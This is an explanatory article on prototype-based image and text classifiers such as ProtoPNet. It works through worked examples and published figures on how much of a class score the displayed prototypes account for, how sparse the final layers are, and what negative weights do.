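# Do the prototypes shown to a user account for a prototype classifier's score?

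## How a prototype network scores a class and explains the score

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies inputs by measuring how closely they resemble stored examples, called prototypes. In image recognition, a prototype usually represents a small part of a training photograph, such as the head of one bird species or the wing of another. The model's predictions are explained with the same kind of comparison used to compute them. If the model labels a photograph as a clay-colored sparrow, the user sees a few regions of that photograph, each beside the training patch it resembles. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the wider field, gives a verbal version, in which the bird belongs to the species because its head and wing bars resemble typical ones that the network has stored from sparrows of that kind.

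Researchers often call these models interpretable by design because the comparisons the user sees are part of the calculation behind the prediction. A post-hoc method instead constructs an explanation afterwards for a model that computes differently. But the user of a prototype network sees only some of the comparisons. A standard network for 200 bird species holds 2,000 prototypes, each of which can raise or lower the score of every species, and an explanation may show three of them. Adding up their contributions shows whether those three account for the score. It is harder to tell whether they account for the decision, which also depends on how the other 199 species scored.

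From the start, prototype networks have computed scores with all their prototypes but shown users only a few. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network for handwritten digits with 15 prototypes, each standing for a whole image. The network encoded an image as a vector of 40 numbers, measured the squared distance from that vector to each prototype, and computed every class's score as a weighted sum of the distances. If each class has one prototype, and the weights make its score the negative of the distance to that prototype, the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. A user who sees that prototype and knows it was the nearest can then derive the prediction. This no longer works once the network learns its weights, and, as Li and colleagues note, the distances to all the prototypes contribute to the probability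 of each class.

### From photograph to logit

Most later work starts from ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"). In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to recognise 200 bird species and 196 car models. Its accuracy on the birds came within 3.5 percentage points of ordinary networks of the same type. Its prototypes represent parts of images, and it adds up similarities, whereas the digit network added up distances.

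An encoder, which is a convolutional neural network, first turns the photograph into a grid of vectors. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 7 rows and 7 columns. Each of its 49 cells holds a patch vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version of the model, that describes roughly one region of the photograph.

A prototype is a learned vector of the same length as a patch vector. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 across the 200 bird classes. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class, so each prototype can be shown as part of a real photograph.

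The network then compares every prototype with all 49 patch vectors. If *d* is the Euclidean distance between a prototype and a patch vector, their similarity is

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the two vectors coincide. The function is steep near zero. With ε set to 0.0001 for illustration, an exact match gives 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. It approaches zero as the distance grows but never reaches it, so every one of the 2,000 prototypes has some similarity to every photograph. This matters for the accounting, because the network has no built-in line between the prototypes that took part in a prediction and those that did not.

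The network keeps the highest of the 49 similarities for a prototype, and this number is the prototype's activation. It measures how strongly the part appears somewhere in the image, so a part that appears in three places counts once. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues report an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

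The last step is a linear layer. For each class it multiplies every activation by a weight, the class connection between that prototype and that class, and adds up the products:

logit of class *k* = *w*(*k*,1)·*a*(1) + *w*(*k*,2)·*a*(2) + … + *w*(*k*,*m*)·*a*(*m*)

Here *a*(*j*) is the activation of prototype *j*, *w*(*k*,*j*) is the weight of its connection to class *k*, and *m* is the number of prototypes. Each product in the sum is the contribution of one prototype, and the sum is the logit, the raw score of the class. Chen and colleagues gave the layer no bias (a constant added to a class's score regardless of the image), so the contributions add up to the whole logit, and one can calculate exactly what fraction of it a given set of prototypes supplies. For the birds, the sum has 2,000 terms per class. The weights start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and at −0.5 for all others, and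 a later stage of training pushes the −0.5s towards zero.

A softmax function converts the 200 logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all 200. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A logit of 30 may therefore belong to a near-certain prediction or to a losing class.

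### What the user sees

Chen and colleagues liken the calculation to a scoring sheet. Their main illustration shows one for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, with one row per prototype. Each row contains the photograph with a box around the matching region, the prototype's patch, the training image it came from, and a heat map, followed by the numbers for that prototype. The network makes the heat map by enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. In the conference version of the paper, the head prototype's activation of 6.499 is multiplied by its class connection of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. A wing prototype adds 4.950 points and a third prototype adds 4.310. An ellipsis follows, with the total of 32.736 under it.

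The three printed rows add up to 16.929, or 52% of the logit. This fraction, the summed contributions of the displayed prototypes divided by the logit, is the logit share. Chen and colleagues print a second sheet for a rival species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, whose three rows supply 6.962 of 16.886 points, a logit share of 41%. Even in the example used to present the method, the printed rows omit about half of the winning score. One photograph is not enough to estimate the average logit share. The ellipsis on these sheets shows that rows are missing, but many displays have neither an ellipsis nor a total.

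Papers differ considerably in what they count as "the explanation". Another illustration in *This Looks Like That* shows only the three prototypes nearest to a test image, which are all wings for a Florida jay and all heads for a cardinal. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the display as the prototypes with the highest "evidence". *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the *k* prototypes with the highest activation, where the developer fixes *k* in advance. In the user study *HIVE* (2021), participants saw the prototypes grouped by class and without their activations, so nobody could compute a logit share from the display. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this arrangement as the opposite of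 how many of these models work.

Showing the activations alone would not have been enough either. ProtoPNet does not normalise its similarity scores across images, as *HIVE* notes, so an activation of 4 may be high for one photograph and middling for another. The user needs the weights and the total as well. (Whether people agree with the network about which patches look alike is a separate question. *HIVE* found no significant correlation between ProtoPNet's scores and the participants' ratings, but the sum comes out the same whether they agree or not.)

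These differences bear on a common claim about prototype models. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, call these models output-complete by design because the explanation and the model are the same function, so the explanation covers the model's output. This is right for the full scoring sheet, but it does not carry over to the three or ten rows that people usually see.

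Two counts describe how long the sheet is. The global size is the number of prototypes in the whole model, which is 2,000 for ProtoPNet on the birds before any pruning. The local size is the number of prototypes counted as used for one prediction. Every activation in ProtoPNet is above zero, so the local size depends on the rule a researcher chooses for what counts as used. Raising accuracy can increase both sizes. Chen and colleagues added together the logits of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images, up from 80.2% for the best single network. They point out that the combined model is interpretable in the same way, with more prototypes for each class. With ten prototypes per class in each network, its sheet has 30 rows for a species' own prototypes and 6,000 rows in all.

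### Strong activation and large contribution

Displaying *k* prototypes requires ranking them, and ranking by activation is not the same as ranking by contribution. The two orders would agree if all the class connections were equal, but the connections differ, and a prototype that matches the image very well may have almost no connection to the predicted class. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, found that the last stage of training even makes some prototypes' connections to their own class negative, so a strong match with one of these prototypes lowers the score it appears to support.

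Soria and colleagues devised a toy network that illustrates the difference. It has five prototypes and two classes, royal penguin and emperor penguin. The table gives its result for one image, and the last column is the contribution to the royal logit minus the contribution to the emperor logit.

| Prototype | Activation | Contribution to royal | Contribution to emperor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
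| Emperor beak | 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Sum | | 115 | 47 | 68 |

The network predicts a royal penguin, 115 to 47. Suppose the explanation shows two prototypes. The two with the highest activation are the royal beak and the emperor neck patch. The beak supplies 80 of the 115 points and the neck patch supplies none, so the pair has a logit share of 70%. The two that contribute most to the royal logit are the royal beak and the royal crests, which have a share of 96%.

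The second list is a better account of the logit, but ranking by activation also has advantages. As Soria and colleagues observe, a user who knows that the display holds the most activated prototypes also knows that no hidden prototype has an activation above the lowest one shown, which here would be 3. The list also includes the emperor neck patch, which is the best reason to doubt the prediction. A list of the largest contributions to the royal logit omits that patch and puts no limit on how strongly the emperor prototypes might be activated.

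### The logit, the margin and the decision

So far, the quantity to explain has been the logit. It is one of three candidates, and a set of prototypes can explain one of them well and another badly.

The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the logit of a rival class. Like the logit, it is a sum over prototypes, but each activation is multiplied by the difference between that prototype's connections to the two classes, as in the last column of the table. The royal beak contributes 80 points to a margin of 68, which is 118% of the margin, compared with 70% of the logit.

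An explanation accounts for the decision when it is sufficient, meaning that the activations it includes rule out every other predicted class, whatever values the other activations take within the limits the explanation sets. The network must therefore predict the same class for every image that fits the explanation, not only the one being explained.

A prototype can raise a class's logit but reduce its margin over a rival, because it can support both classes. The black back and white belly, for example, adds 5 points to the royal logit but takes 2 off the margin. Explaining the margin does not guarantee the decision, because the margin compares two classes on one image, while a guarantee has to hold against every rival class and on every image that fits the stated activations. Explaining the logit does not guarantee the decision either, because a rival's score can rise while the predicted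 class's logit stays the same. Soria and colleagues show this with a second image, on which the emperor beak has an activation of 6 and the emperor neck patch 7, and everything else is unchanged. The royal beak is still the most activated prototype, at 8, and still supplies 70% of a royal logit of 115, but the emperor logit is now 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

Chen and colleagues also use the margin between the two highest logits in a theorem about the training step that moves each prototype onto a real training patch. This step shifts the activations and might change the predicted class. They prove that an image classified correctly before the step keeps its predicted class if the margin is at least 2Δ, where Δ = *m*′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), *m*′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. A bound on the winning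 logit alone would not guarantee this, because another class's logit could be higher. With ten prototypes per class, the required margin is between 13.9 and 16.2, depending on δ. The proof assumes small movements and a simplified final layer, with weights of 1 for a class's own prototypes and 0 for the rest, so measuring the margin in a trained network is not enough to apply the theorem.

### When three prototypes supply more than the whole logit

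A logit share is not a percentage of a whole when some contributions are negative. In an invented example with six prototypes, four belong to the predicted class and have a connection of 1 to it. The other two belong to a rival class and have a connection of −0.5 to the predicted class, which is the initial value in ProtoPNet's training.

| Prototype | Activation | Class connection | Contribution |
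|---|---|---|---|
| Own class, A | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Own class, B | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Own class, C | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Own class, D | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Rival class, E | 2.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Rival class, F | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The own-class prototypes add 8.5 points and the rival's subtract 1.9, for a logit of 6.6. The three strongest own-class prototypes, A, B and C, contribute 7.5 points, so an explanation that displays these three has a logit share of 7.5/6.6, or 114%.

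If the explanation instead displays the three highest activations regardless of class, it shows A, B and E, whose contributions sum to 3.0 + 2.5 − 1.1 = 4.4, a logit share of 67%. Ranking the two displays by logit share would favor the one with A, B and C, which has the higher share because it omits all the evidence against the class. The display with A, B and E includes the largest piece of that evidence.

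One can instead divide by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, which is 8.5 + 1.9 = 10.4. On this measure, the set A, B, C accounts for 72% of the total and the set A, B, E for 63%. A set's share cannot exceed 100%, and it reaches 100% only when the set includes every prototype with a non-zero contribution. This measure still covers only one class's logit. If the rival class has the mirror-image connections, 1 to its own two prototypes and −0.5 to the other four, its logit is 3.8 − 4.25 = −0.45 and the margin between the two classes is 7.05. A, B and C then contribute 11.25 points to the margin, or 160% of it.

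A logit share near or above 100% does not show that the explanation is complete. When the share is above 100%, an attentive reader can at least tell that a negative contribution is missing. A share of exactly 100% gives no such sign, because the omitted contributions can cancel. If D's activation rises from 1.0 to 1.9 and nothing else changes, the logit becomes 9.4 − 1.9 = 7.5. A, B and C contribute 7.5, so their share is 100%, although the display omits half of the six prototypes and a third of all the contributions by size.

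## Final layers that connect many prototypes to each class

The number of rows a display leaves out depends on the final layer. A prototype whose connection to a class is zero adds nothing to that class's logit, however strongly it activates, so an explanation can omit it without losing anything. The full scoring sheet for a class is nearly as long as the list of prototypes if the final layer is dense, with mostly non-zero connections, but short if the layer is sparse, with nearly all connections zero. ProtoPNet's final layer for the birds has 2,000 prototypes × 200 classes = 400,000 weights, of which 2,000 connect a prototype to its own class and 398,000 connect prototypes to other classes.

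### How the layer gets its weights

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages. During the first they hold the final layer fixed at its initial weights, 1 for own-class connections and −0.5 for the rest, and train the encoder and the prototypes. The negative weights have a purpose. If a patch of a sparrow photograph comes too close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow class loses points, the training error rises, and the network learns to keep the two apart. The second stage moves each prototype onto a real training patch. The third freezes everything except the final layer and chooses its weights to minimise

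average cross-entropy + λ · (sum of |*w*(*k*,*j*)| over all prototypes *j* that do not belong to class *k*)

Cross-entropy is the usual training error of a classifier, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The second term is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. It pulls on a weight of 0.01 as hard as on a weight of 0.5, so it can take weights all the way to zero. (A penalty on the squares of the weights would fade as they shrank.)

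Once training has converged, an other-class weight can rest at zero only if

|average over the training images of (*p*(*k*) − *y*(*k*)) · *a*(*j*)| ≤ λ

where *p*(*k*) is the probability the network gives to class *k*, *y*(*k*) is 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest, and *a*(*j*) is the activation of prototype *j*. In words, a prototype keeps a connection to a class that is not its own if its activation goes along with the network's remaining errors about that class. A network that makes few errors on its training images has little use for such connections.

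The initial weights have an odd effect on the accounting. Let *A*(*k*) be the summed activations of class *k*'s own prototypes and *S* the sum over all 2,000. Before any fine-tuning,

logit of class *k* = *A*(*k*) − 0.5 · (*S* − *A*(*k*)) = 1.5 · *A*(*k*) − 0.5 · *S*

Suppose the ten own-class prototypes each have an activation of 4 and the other 1,990 each have an activation of 0.7. The logit is 40 − 696.5 = −656.5. Three own-class prototypes contribute 12 points, so their share of the logit is about −2%, but the class may still win easily. The total activation *S* is the same for every class, so it cancels from every margin. A layer with weights of 1.5 and 0 would therefore give the same probabilities and predictions, and the ten own-class prototypes would account for the whole logit. The −0.5 weights dominate the logit, but as long as they are all equal, they don't affect which class wins.

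The penalty could therefore, in principle, remove all 398,000 other-class weights without reducing accuracy if each own-class weight rose from 1 to 1.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches this solution.

### Sparsity on four datasets

Schlinge and colleagues counted the connections that remain after training. They trained ProtoPNet and two later models, ProtoPool (in which classes share prototypes) and PIP-Net (which allows no negative weights). Two of their four datasets are the usual ones, CUB200 (200 bird species) and Cars196 (196 car models). The third, NICO, has ten kinds of animal, and they split it so that the test photographs have different backgrounds from the training photographs. In the fourth, AwA2, the model predicts which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, the animal has, instead of naming the animal.

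All the models used the same type of encoder, a ResNet-50. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into four parts, each of which served once as the validation set, so every figure is an average over four runs. They defined

sparsity = (number of weights between −0.001 and 0.001) / (number of all weights)

negative-to-positive ratio = (number of weights below −0.001) / (number of weights above 0.001)

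They also started the other-class weights at 0 instead of −0.5, because with −0.5 they could not reach the sparsity that Chen and colleagues had aimed for. This changes what the results mean, because a layer that starts with only own-class connections already has a sparsity of 1 − 1/*K* before fine-tuning, where *K* is the number of outputs. For the birds, that is 99.5%. The L1 penalty then has no −0.5 weights to remove and can only limit the connections that fine-tuning would add.

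The table shows the results for ProtoPNet. The starting sparsity and the connections per output are arithmetic from the published sizes and percentages.

| Dataset | Prototypes × outputs | Starting sparsity | Measured sparsity | Non-zero connections per output | Negative-to-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 2,000 × 200 | 99.5% | 99.30% | about 14 of 2,000 | 0.25 |
| Cars196 | 1,960 × 196 | 99.5% | 99.35% | about 13 of 1,960 | 0.10 |
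| NICO | 50 × 10 | 90.0% | 60.25% | about 20 of 50 | 0.46 |
| AwA2 | 490 × 49 | 98.0% | 18.27% | about 400 of 490 | 0.95 |

On all four datasets the trained layer is less sparse than the layer it started from, though on the birds the difference is small. If each bird class kept its own ten prototypes, fine-tuning gave it about four more, and a display with 14 rows would account for nearly the whole logit. If all 1,986 connections below the threshold had weights just under 0.001 and the same sign, and the average activation were 1, together they would change the logit by about 2 points, or 6% of a logit the size of the red-bellied woodpecker's 32.7. The true amount is probably much smaller.

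The woodpecker sheet is consistent with a sparse final layer. Its three printed rows leave 15.8 points unexplained, and the class's seven other prototypes could account for them by contributing 2.3 points each, about half as much as the weakest printed row. Because each class still has ten prototypes of its own, three rows may omit half the logit even when the final layer is very sparse.

The final layer for AwA2 has 24,010 weights, a seventeenth as many as the layer for the birds, but about seven times as many of them are non-zero (19,600 against 2,800). A display of three or even ten prototypes shows a tiny part of a sum with 400 terms, about half of them negative. Schlinge and colleagues had tried to prevent negative weights by training on an error based on the gaps between the scores of present and absent attributes, because the common alternatives tend to produce negative weights for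 absent ones. The ratio was still 0.95.

The complete sheet for one output needs one row per connection. The number of connections does not show how much of the logit comes from the three largest contributions, because most of the 400 could be tiny, and the study does not report the distribution of their sizes. Even a short sheet for one class does not fully explain the decision, which also depends on the other classes' scores. With 14 connections per bird class, the margin over one rival can involve 28 prototypes, and a comparison with all 199 rivals involves every prototype connected to any class.

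### Why descriptions of the same model disagree

The figures for birds and cars appear to contradict a more recent paper, *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), which describes traditional ProtoPNets as having "dense classification heads", meaning that every prototype slightly influences every class. *Beyond L2* makes this claim to contrast ProtoPNet with PIP-Net, and reports no sparsity figure for the ProtoPNets trained in the study.

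Much of the disagreement may come from initialisation. If the other-class weights start at −0.5 and the third stage is short or missing, all 400,000 weights stay non-zero. *Beyond L2* lists a warm-up phase, the main training and a periodic projection of prototypes onto training patches, but no separate L1 stage for the final layer. Schlinge and colleagues started the other-class weights at 0, so they would have seen a sparse layer on the birds even if fine-tuning had done nothing.

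Schlinge and colleagues do not explain why the −0.5 weights did not disappear in their experiments. They may have trained the final layer for too few steps. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that the original ProtoPNet code optimises the final layer five times, for 20 passes through the training data each time. Chen and colleagues had also enlarged the training set beforehand with altered copies of the images, whereas Schlinge and colleagues altered images as they loaded them, which gives fewer steps per pass. If one step moves a weight by at most 0.0001, a weight needs at least 5,000 steps to go from −0.5 to zero.

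The sparsity formula's threshold also matters, because it counts a weight of 0.0004 as zero. Ordinary gradient descent with an L1 penalty seldom makes weights exactly zero, and they tend to end up jittering around it. Soria and colleagues, however, compute guarantees about predictions, which have to allow for the effect of every weight that is not exactly zero. A layer that is 99% sparse by the formula can therefore have no weights that are exactly zero. Their word "slightly" describes these leftover weights better than it describes −0.5, which is half the size of an own-class connection.

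The difference between datasets still needs explaining, since ProtoPNet started from 0 on all four and yet became dense on AwA2. On NICO, which has ten classes, the condition for a weight to rest at zero may be harder to meet. Probabilities sum to 1, so each class receives a tenth of the total on average with ten classes, and a two-hundredth with 200. The errors that pull on a single weight therefore tend to be larger with ten classes, while λ stayed the same because Schlinge and colleagues kept the published loss weights on every dataset. On AwA2, the attributes come from the species and not from the photograph, so a prototype that recognises a zebra's stripes is evidence for every other attribute of zebras, and connections to all of them are useful. Both explanations fit the numbers, but nobody has tested them.

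The task cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two models stayed sparse on AwA2, ProtoPool at 96.43% and PIP-Net at 98.68%. (ProtoPool's percentage is not directly comparable, as its final layer connects classes to slots that hold prototypes, not to the prototypes themselves.)

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, shows how much results can change even when the dataset and model stay the same. It trained ProtoPNet on birds, dogs and cars with the same 0 and 1 initialisation, using either photographs cropped to the object or whole photographs, with four random seeds for each version. The numbers of connections per class are again calculated by arithmetic.

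| Dataset | Photographs | Accuracy | Sparsity | Non-zero connections per class | Negative-to-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | cropped | 68.6% | 99.36% | about 13 of 2,000 | 0.16 |
| Birds | whole | 63.5% | 83.77% | about 325 of 2,000 | 0.82 |
| Dogs | cropped | 75.2% | 97.11% | about 35 of 1,200 | 0.35 |
| Dogs | whole | 72.1% | 91.70% | about 100 of 1,200 | 0.65 |
| Cars | cropped | 81.9% | 99.23% | about 15 of 1,960 | 0.14 |
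| Cars | whole | 73.4% | 99.08% | about 18 of 1,960 | 0.42 |

Without cropping, the number of prototypes that feed each bird class grows 25-fold. This does not seem to be because a network that makes more errors needs more connections to correct them, since accuracy fell furthest on the cars, where sparsity barely changed. ProtoPool became sparser on whole bird photographs, at 99.45% instead of 97.41%. Meinert and colleagues also searched for new training settings for the whole photographs, so cropping was not the only difference. Whatever the cause, a reader who knows only that a model is "ProtoPNet on CUB200" can't tell whether it is sparse or dense without counting that particular network's weights.

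The same applies to Carmichael and colleagues' count of 4,000 elements in a ProtoPNet explanation for one bird class, made up of 2,000 similarity scores and 2,000 weights. This count is correct if every connection is non-zero, but for the layer with 14 connections per class, 14 scores and 14 weights give nearly the same result. Their own model, PixPNet, replaces the final layer with a plain sum of each class's ten activations, which reduces the count to 10. One version reached 81.8% accuracy on uncropped bird photographs, but PixPNet also changed the encoder and the similarity function, so this result does not isolate the effect of removing the other-class connections.

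### Fewer connections and fewer prototypes

Sparsity describes how many prototypes connect to one class, whereas global size counts every prototype with at least one non-zero connection. ProtoMask, a variant of ProtoPNet, illustrates the difference. It cuts each photograph into segments and encodes each one separately, so that a prototype cannot depend on the rest of the image. With one of two segmentation methods, it reached a sparsity of 99.47% on the birds, or between 10 and 11 connections per class, with a negative-to-positive ratio of 0.01. The final layer had hardly changed from its initial state. The global size was still at its starting value of 2,000, and it did not fall on the dogs or the cars either.

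Meinert and colleagues conclude that the L1 term did not affect the number of prototypes in use, at least with their settings. As Chen and colleagues defined it, the penalty could hardly have changed that number, because it applies only to the weights connecting a prototype to other classes, and a prototype that stays connected to its own class still counts as used.

Chen and colleagues reduce the global size with a separate pruning step, which removes prototypes that seem to represent background instead of a part of the bird. Schlinge and colleagues applied this step after training. On the birds, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They infer that even prototypes with no clear link to one class contribute significantly to classification, and that ProtoPNet depends on a "complex and sensitive interplay" among its prototypes. The accuracies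 only weakly support this, because the drop on the birds is smaller than the standard deviation across the four runs (1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after), and accuracy on NICO rose slightly.

Schlinge and colleagues were also surprised that the layer became slightly less sparse after pruning. On the birds, sparsity fell from 99.30% to 99.10%, which raises the connections per class from about 14 to 17 or 18. Deleting prototypes cannot create connections, so any real increase must come from retraining the layer on the remaining prototypes. The increase may not be real, because sparsity varied by more than that between the pruned models (a standard deviation of 0.38 points). The negative-to-positive ratio improved on the birds, from 0.25 to 0.19. Schlinge and colleagues read this as further support for the interplay, because to them it suggests that the network learned intricate negative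 relations during fine-tuning even though its other-class weights started at 0. On the other three datasets, the ratio got worse after pruning, for example from 0.10 to 0.15 on the cars.

### Prototype classifiers for text

Even a very sparse layer does not help the user if the display ignores it. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, examined three prototype classifiers for text, proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient. In these a language model such as BERT encodes a text, and the classifier compares the encoding with prototypes that each stand for a whole training text. The developers of proto-lm and ProtoTEx say that their explanations show the most influential prototypes, but both select them by proximity to the input alone and disregard the class connections. As in the penguin example, the prototypes selected this way need not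 be the largest contributors. (ProtoPatient has one prototype per class and no weights, so the problem cannot arise there.)

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose ranking prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class's logit. They also require that no weight connecting a prototype to a class be negative. With negative weights, a class can win mainly through evidence against its rivals, and the ranking then no longer shows which prototypes decided the prediction. In proto-lm, they set the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own to zero after training. In ProtoTEx, where prototypes have no fixed class, they set negative weights to zero during training.

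Accuracy changed by an average of +0.7 points for proto-lm and −2.9 for ProtoTEx, over 23 combinations of a language model and a task for each. A single combination accounts for more than half of proto-lm's average gain, but the result gives no sign that the other-class connections contributed much to its accuracy. ProtoTEx lost up to 14.5 points on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspect that the loss came from another change they made at the same time, moving every prototype onto the encoding of a real training text, as ProtoPNet already does. They did not test the two changes separately, so the effect of the non-negative weights on accuracy remains unknown. They also describe ProtoTEx as multiplying each weight by the raw distance, which is large when a text does *not* resemble the prototype. With only positive weights, the prototypes at the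 top of the new ranking may therefore be the ones least like the input.

The argument rests on how the models compute their scores, not on a count of bad explanations. Koulogeorge and colleagues say that no existing metric can measure this kind of fault, and they do not report how often the nearest prototype differed from the one with the largest contribution, or what share of the logit came from the prototypes selected by either ranking. They also say they know of no prototype network for images with the same flaw. But selecting prototypes by activation alone is common for image models too. Schlinge and colleagues computed their measures of prototype quality on the five most activated prototypes of each image, because this matches what users see. On AwA2, each score sums about 400 positive and negative contributions, so those five could easily include prototypes with negative contributions.

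## Negative weights and evidence against a class

When a prototype has a negative connection to a class, resemblance to that prototype lowers the class's score. If a bird's head activates a Brewer's sparrow prototype at 4, and that prototype's connection to the clay-colored sparrow class has a weight of −0.5, the match lowers the clay-colored sparrow's logit by 2.

Chen and colleagues wanted their trained networks to have few connections with negative weights, to avoid what they call a "negative reasoning process", in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it does not belong to another. Suppose the woodpecker prototypes have negative weights to the sparrow class, so that their activations lower the sparrow's logit. When nothing in a photograph resembles a woodpecker, these activations are low and subtract little, so the sparrow's score partly reflects the absence of a woodpecker.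 This is a poor reason for a prediction among 200 species, since ruling out the woodpecker leaves 199 candidates.

Whether a negative weight has this effect depends on what the layer multiplies it by and on the weights connecting the same prototype to the other classes.

### When the layer takes distances

In the digit network of Li and colleagues, the final layer multiplies its weights by squared distances, which reverses the usual meaning of a weight's sign. One prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 to the class 8. An image at a squared distance of 2 from this prototype loses 41 points from its score for 8, while an image at a squared distance of 0.1 loses only 2. The network predicts the digit that loses the fewest points. Positive weights allow reasoning by elimination. The same prototype has a weight of 7.77 to the class 1, so the less an image looks like this 8, the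 higher its score for 1.

In this network, a prototype's share of a logit does not measure how well it explains the prediction. An exact match has a distance of zero and contributes nothing to any logit, so the prototype that best explains a prediction may account for close to 0% of the score.

For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight is for the digit that the prototype looks like. The exception looks like a 2, and the table compares some of its weights with those of the two other prototypes that look like a 2.

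| Prototype | Weight to 2 | Weight to 7 | Weight to 8 | Weight to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "2" | −8.78 | −0.36 | 1.69 | 3.49 |
| Another "2" | −13.31 | 1.59 | 3.18 | 2.19 |
| The exception | −2.69 | −4.82 | −4.14 | 4.95 |

Li and colleagues interpret the exception as a prototype that the digits 2, 7 and 8 share. It would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden, and like an 8 if a line joined its upper-left end to its lower-right end. An image far from this prototype is therefore unlikely to be any of the three digits.

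The prediction depends on the differences between the weights in a row. Each unit of squared distance from the exception raises the score for 9 by 4.95 + 4.82 = 9.77 points relative to 7, but by only 7.64 relative to 2. Closeness to this prototype therefore favors 7 over 2, yet a user who saw the prototype beside a handwritten 2 would naturally take it as a reason for the prediction.

### What the starting weights do

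Differences between weights matter just as much in ProtoPNet. With its starting weights of 1 and −0.5, the total activation of all the prototypes cancels from the margin of class *c* over class *k*, which leaves

margin = 1.5 · (*A*(*c*) − *A*(*k*))

where *A*(*c*) and *A*(*k*) are the summed activations of each class's own prototypes. If these are 25 and 2, and the activations of all the prototypes add up to 423, the logits are −174 and −208.5 but the margin is 34.5.

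With these weights, the class whose own prototypes have the highest total activation always wins. No class can win by elimination, even though 199 of every 200 weights are negative. Resemblance to a rival still counts against the predicted class, but the weights only determine how much of the effect is subtracted from the predicted class's score and how much is added to the rival's. If a prototype of class *k* has an activation of 2, the weights 1 and −0.5 add 2 points to class *k* and subtract 1 from class *c*. The equivalent weights 1.5 and 0 add 3 points to class *k* and don't change class *c*'s score. In both cases, class *c*'s margin over class *k* falls by 3.

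The cancellation also means that training did not need the −0.5 weights to keep sparrow patches away from woodpecker prototypes. A layer fixed at 1.5 and 0 would produce the same error on every image and the same corrections to the encoder and the prototypes. When a sparrow patch resembles a woodpecker prototype, raising the woodpecker score pushes the two apart in training just as well as lowering the sparrow score. ProtoPool's final layer, as Schlinge and colleagues describe it, starts at 1 and 0, with no negative weights.

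Chen and colleagues' theorem about moving prototypes onto training patches also holds for the real starting weights if the required margin rises from 2Δ to 3Δ, because those weights multiply every margin by 1.5. For ten prototypes per class, 3Δ is between 20.8 and 24.3 points.

A prototype's negative evidence against the other classes cancels unless training makes its weights to those classes unequal. Suppose the Brewer's sparrow prototype has a weight of −0.8 to the clay-colored sparrow and −0.5 to the remaining 198 species. An activation of 4 then lowers the clay-colored sparrow's score by 1.2 points relative to each of those 198, so a match to this head is evidence against the clay-colored sparrow in particular.

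### Rewriting a layer without negative weights

The same kind of cancellation can remove the negative weights from any final layer. Like the result above, this is elementary algebra and does not depend on an experiment. For each prototype *j*, let *b*(*j*) be the smallest of its weights to any class, and subtract it from all of them:

new weight *w*′(*k*,*j*) = *w*(*k*,*j*) − *b*(*j*)

Every new weight is zero or positive. The logits become

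new logit of class *k* = old logit of class *k* − (*b*(1)·*a*(1) + *b*(2)·*a*(2) + … + *b*(*m*)·*a*(*m*))

The bracket contains no *k*, so every class's logit changes by the same amount. That amount varies between images, but on any one image the margins, probabilities and predictions stay the same. This argument applies only when the classes compete with one another. If the network decided on each attribute separately, by comparing its score with a fixed threshold, shifting the scores could change the decisions, and the sign of a weight would be meaningful on its own.

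In the invented example with six prototypes, A to D belong to the predicted class and E and F belong to its only rival. The rewriting changes the weights from 1 and −0.5 to 1.5 and 0, and the contributions to the predicted class change as follows.

| Prototype | Activation | Contribution with weights 1 and −0.5 | Contribution with weights 1.5 and 0 | Contribution to the margin, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
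| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
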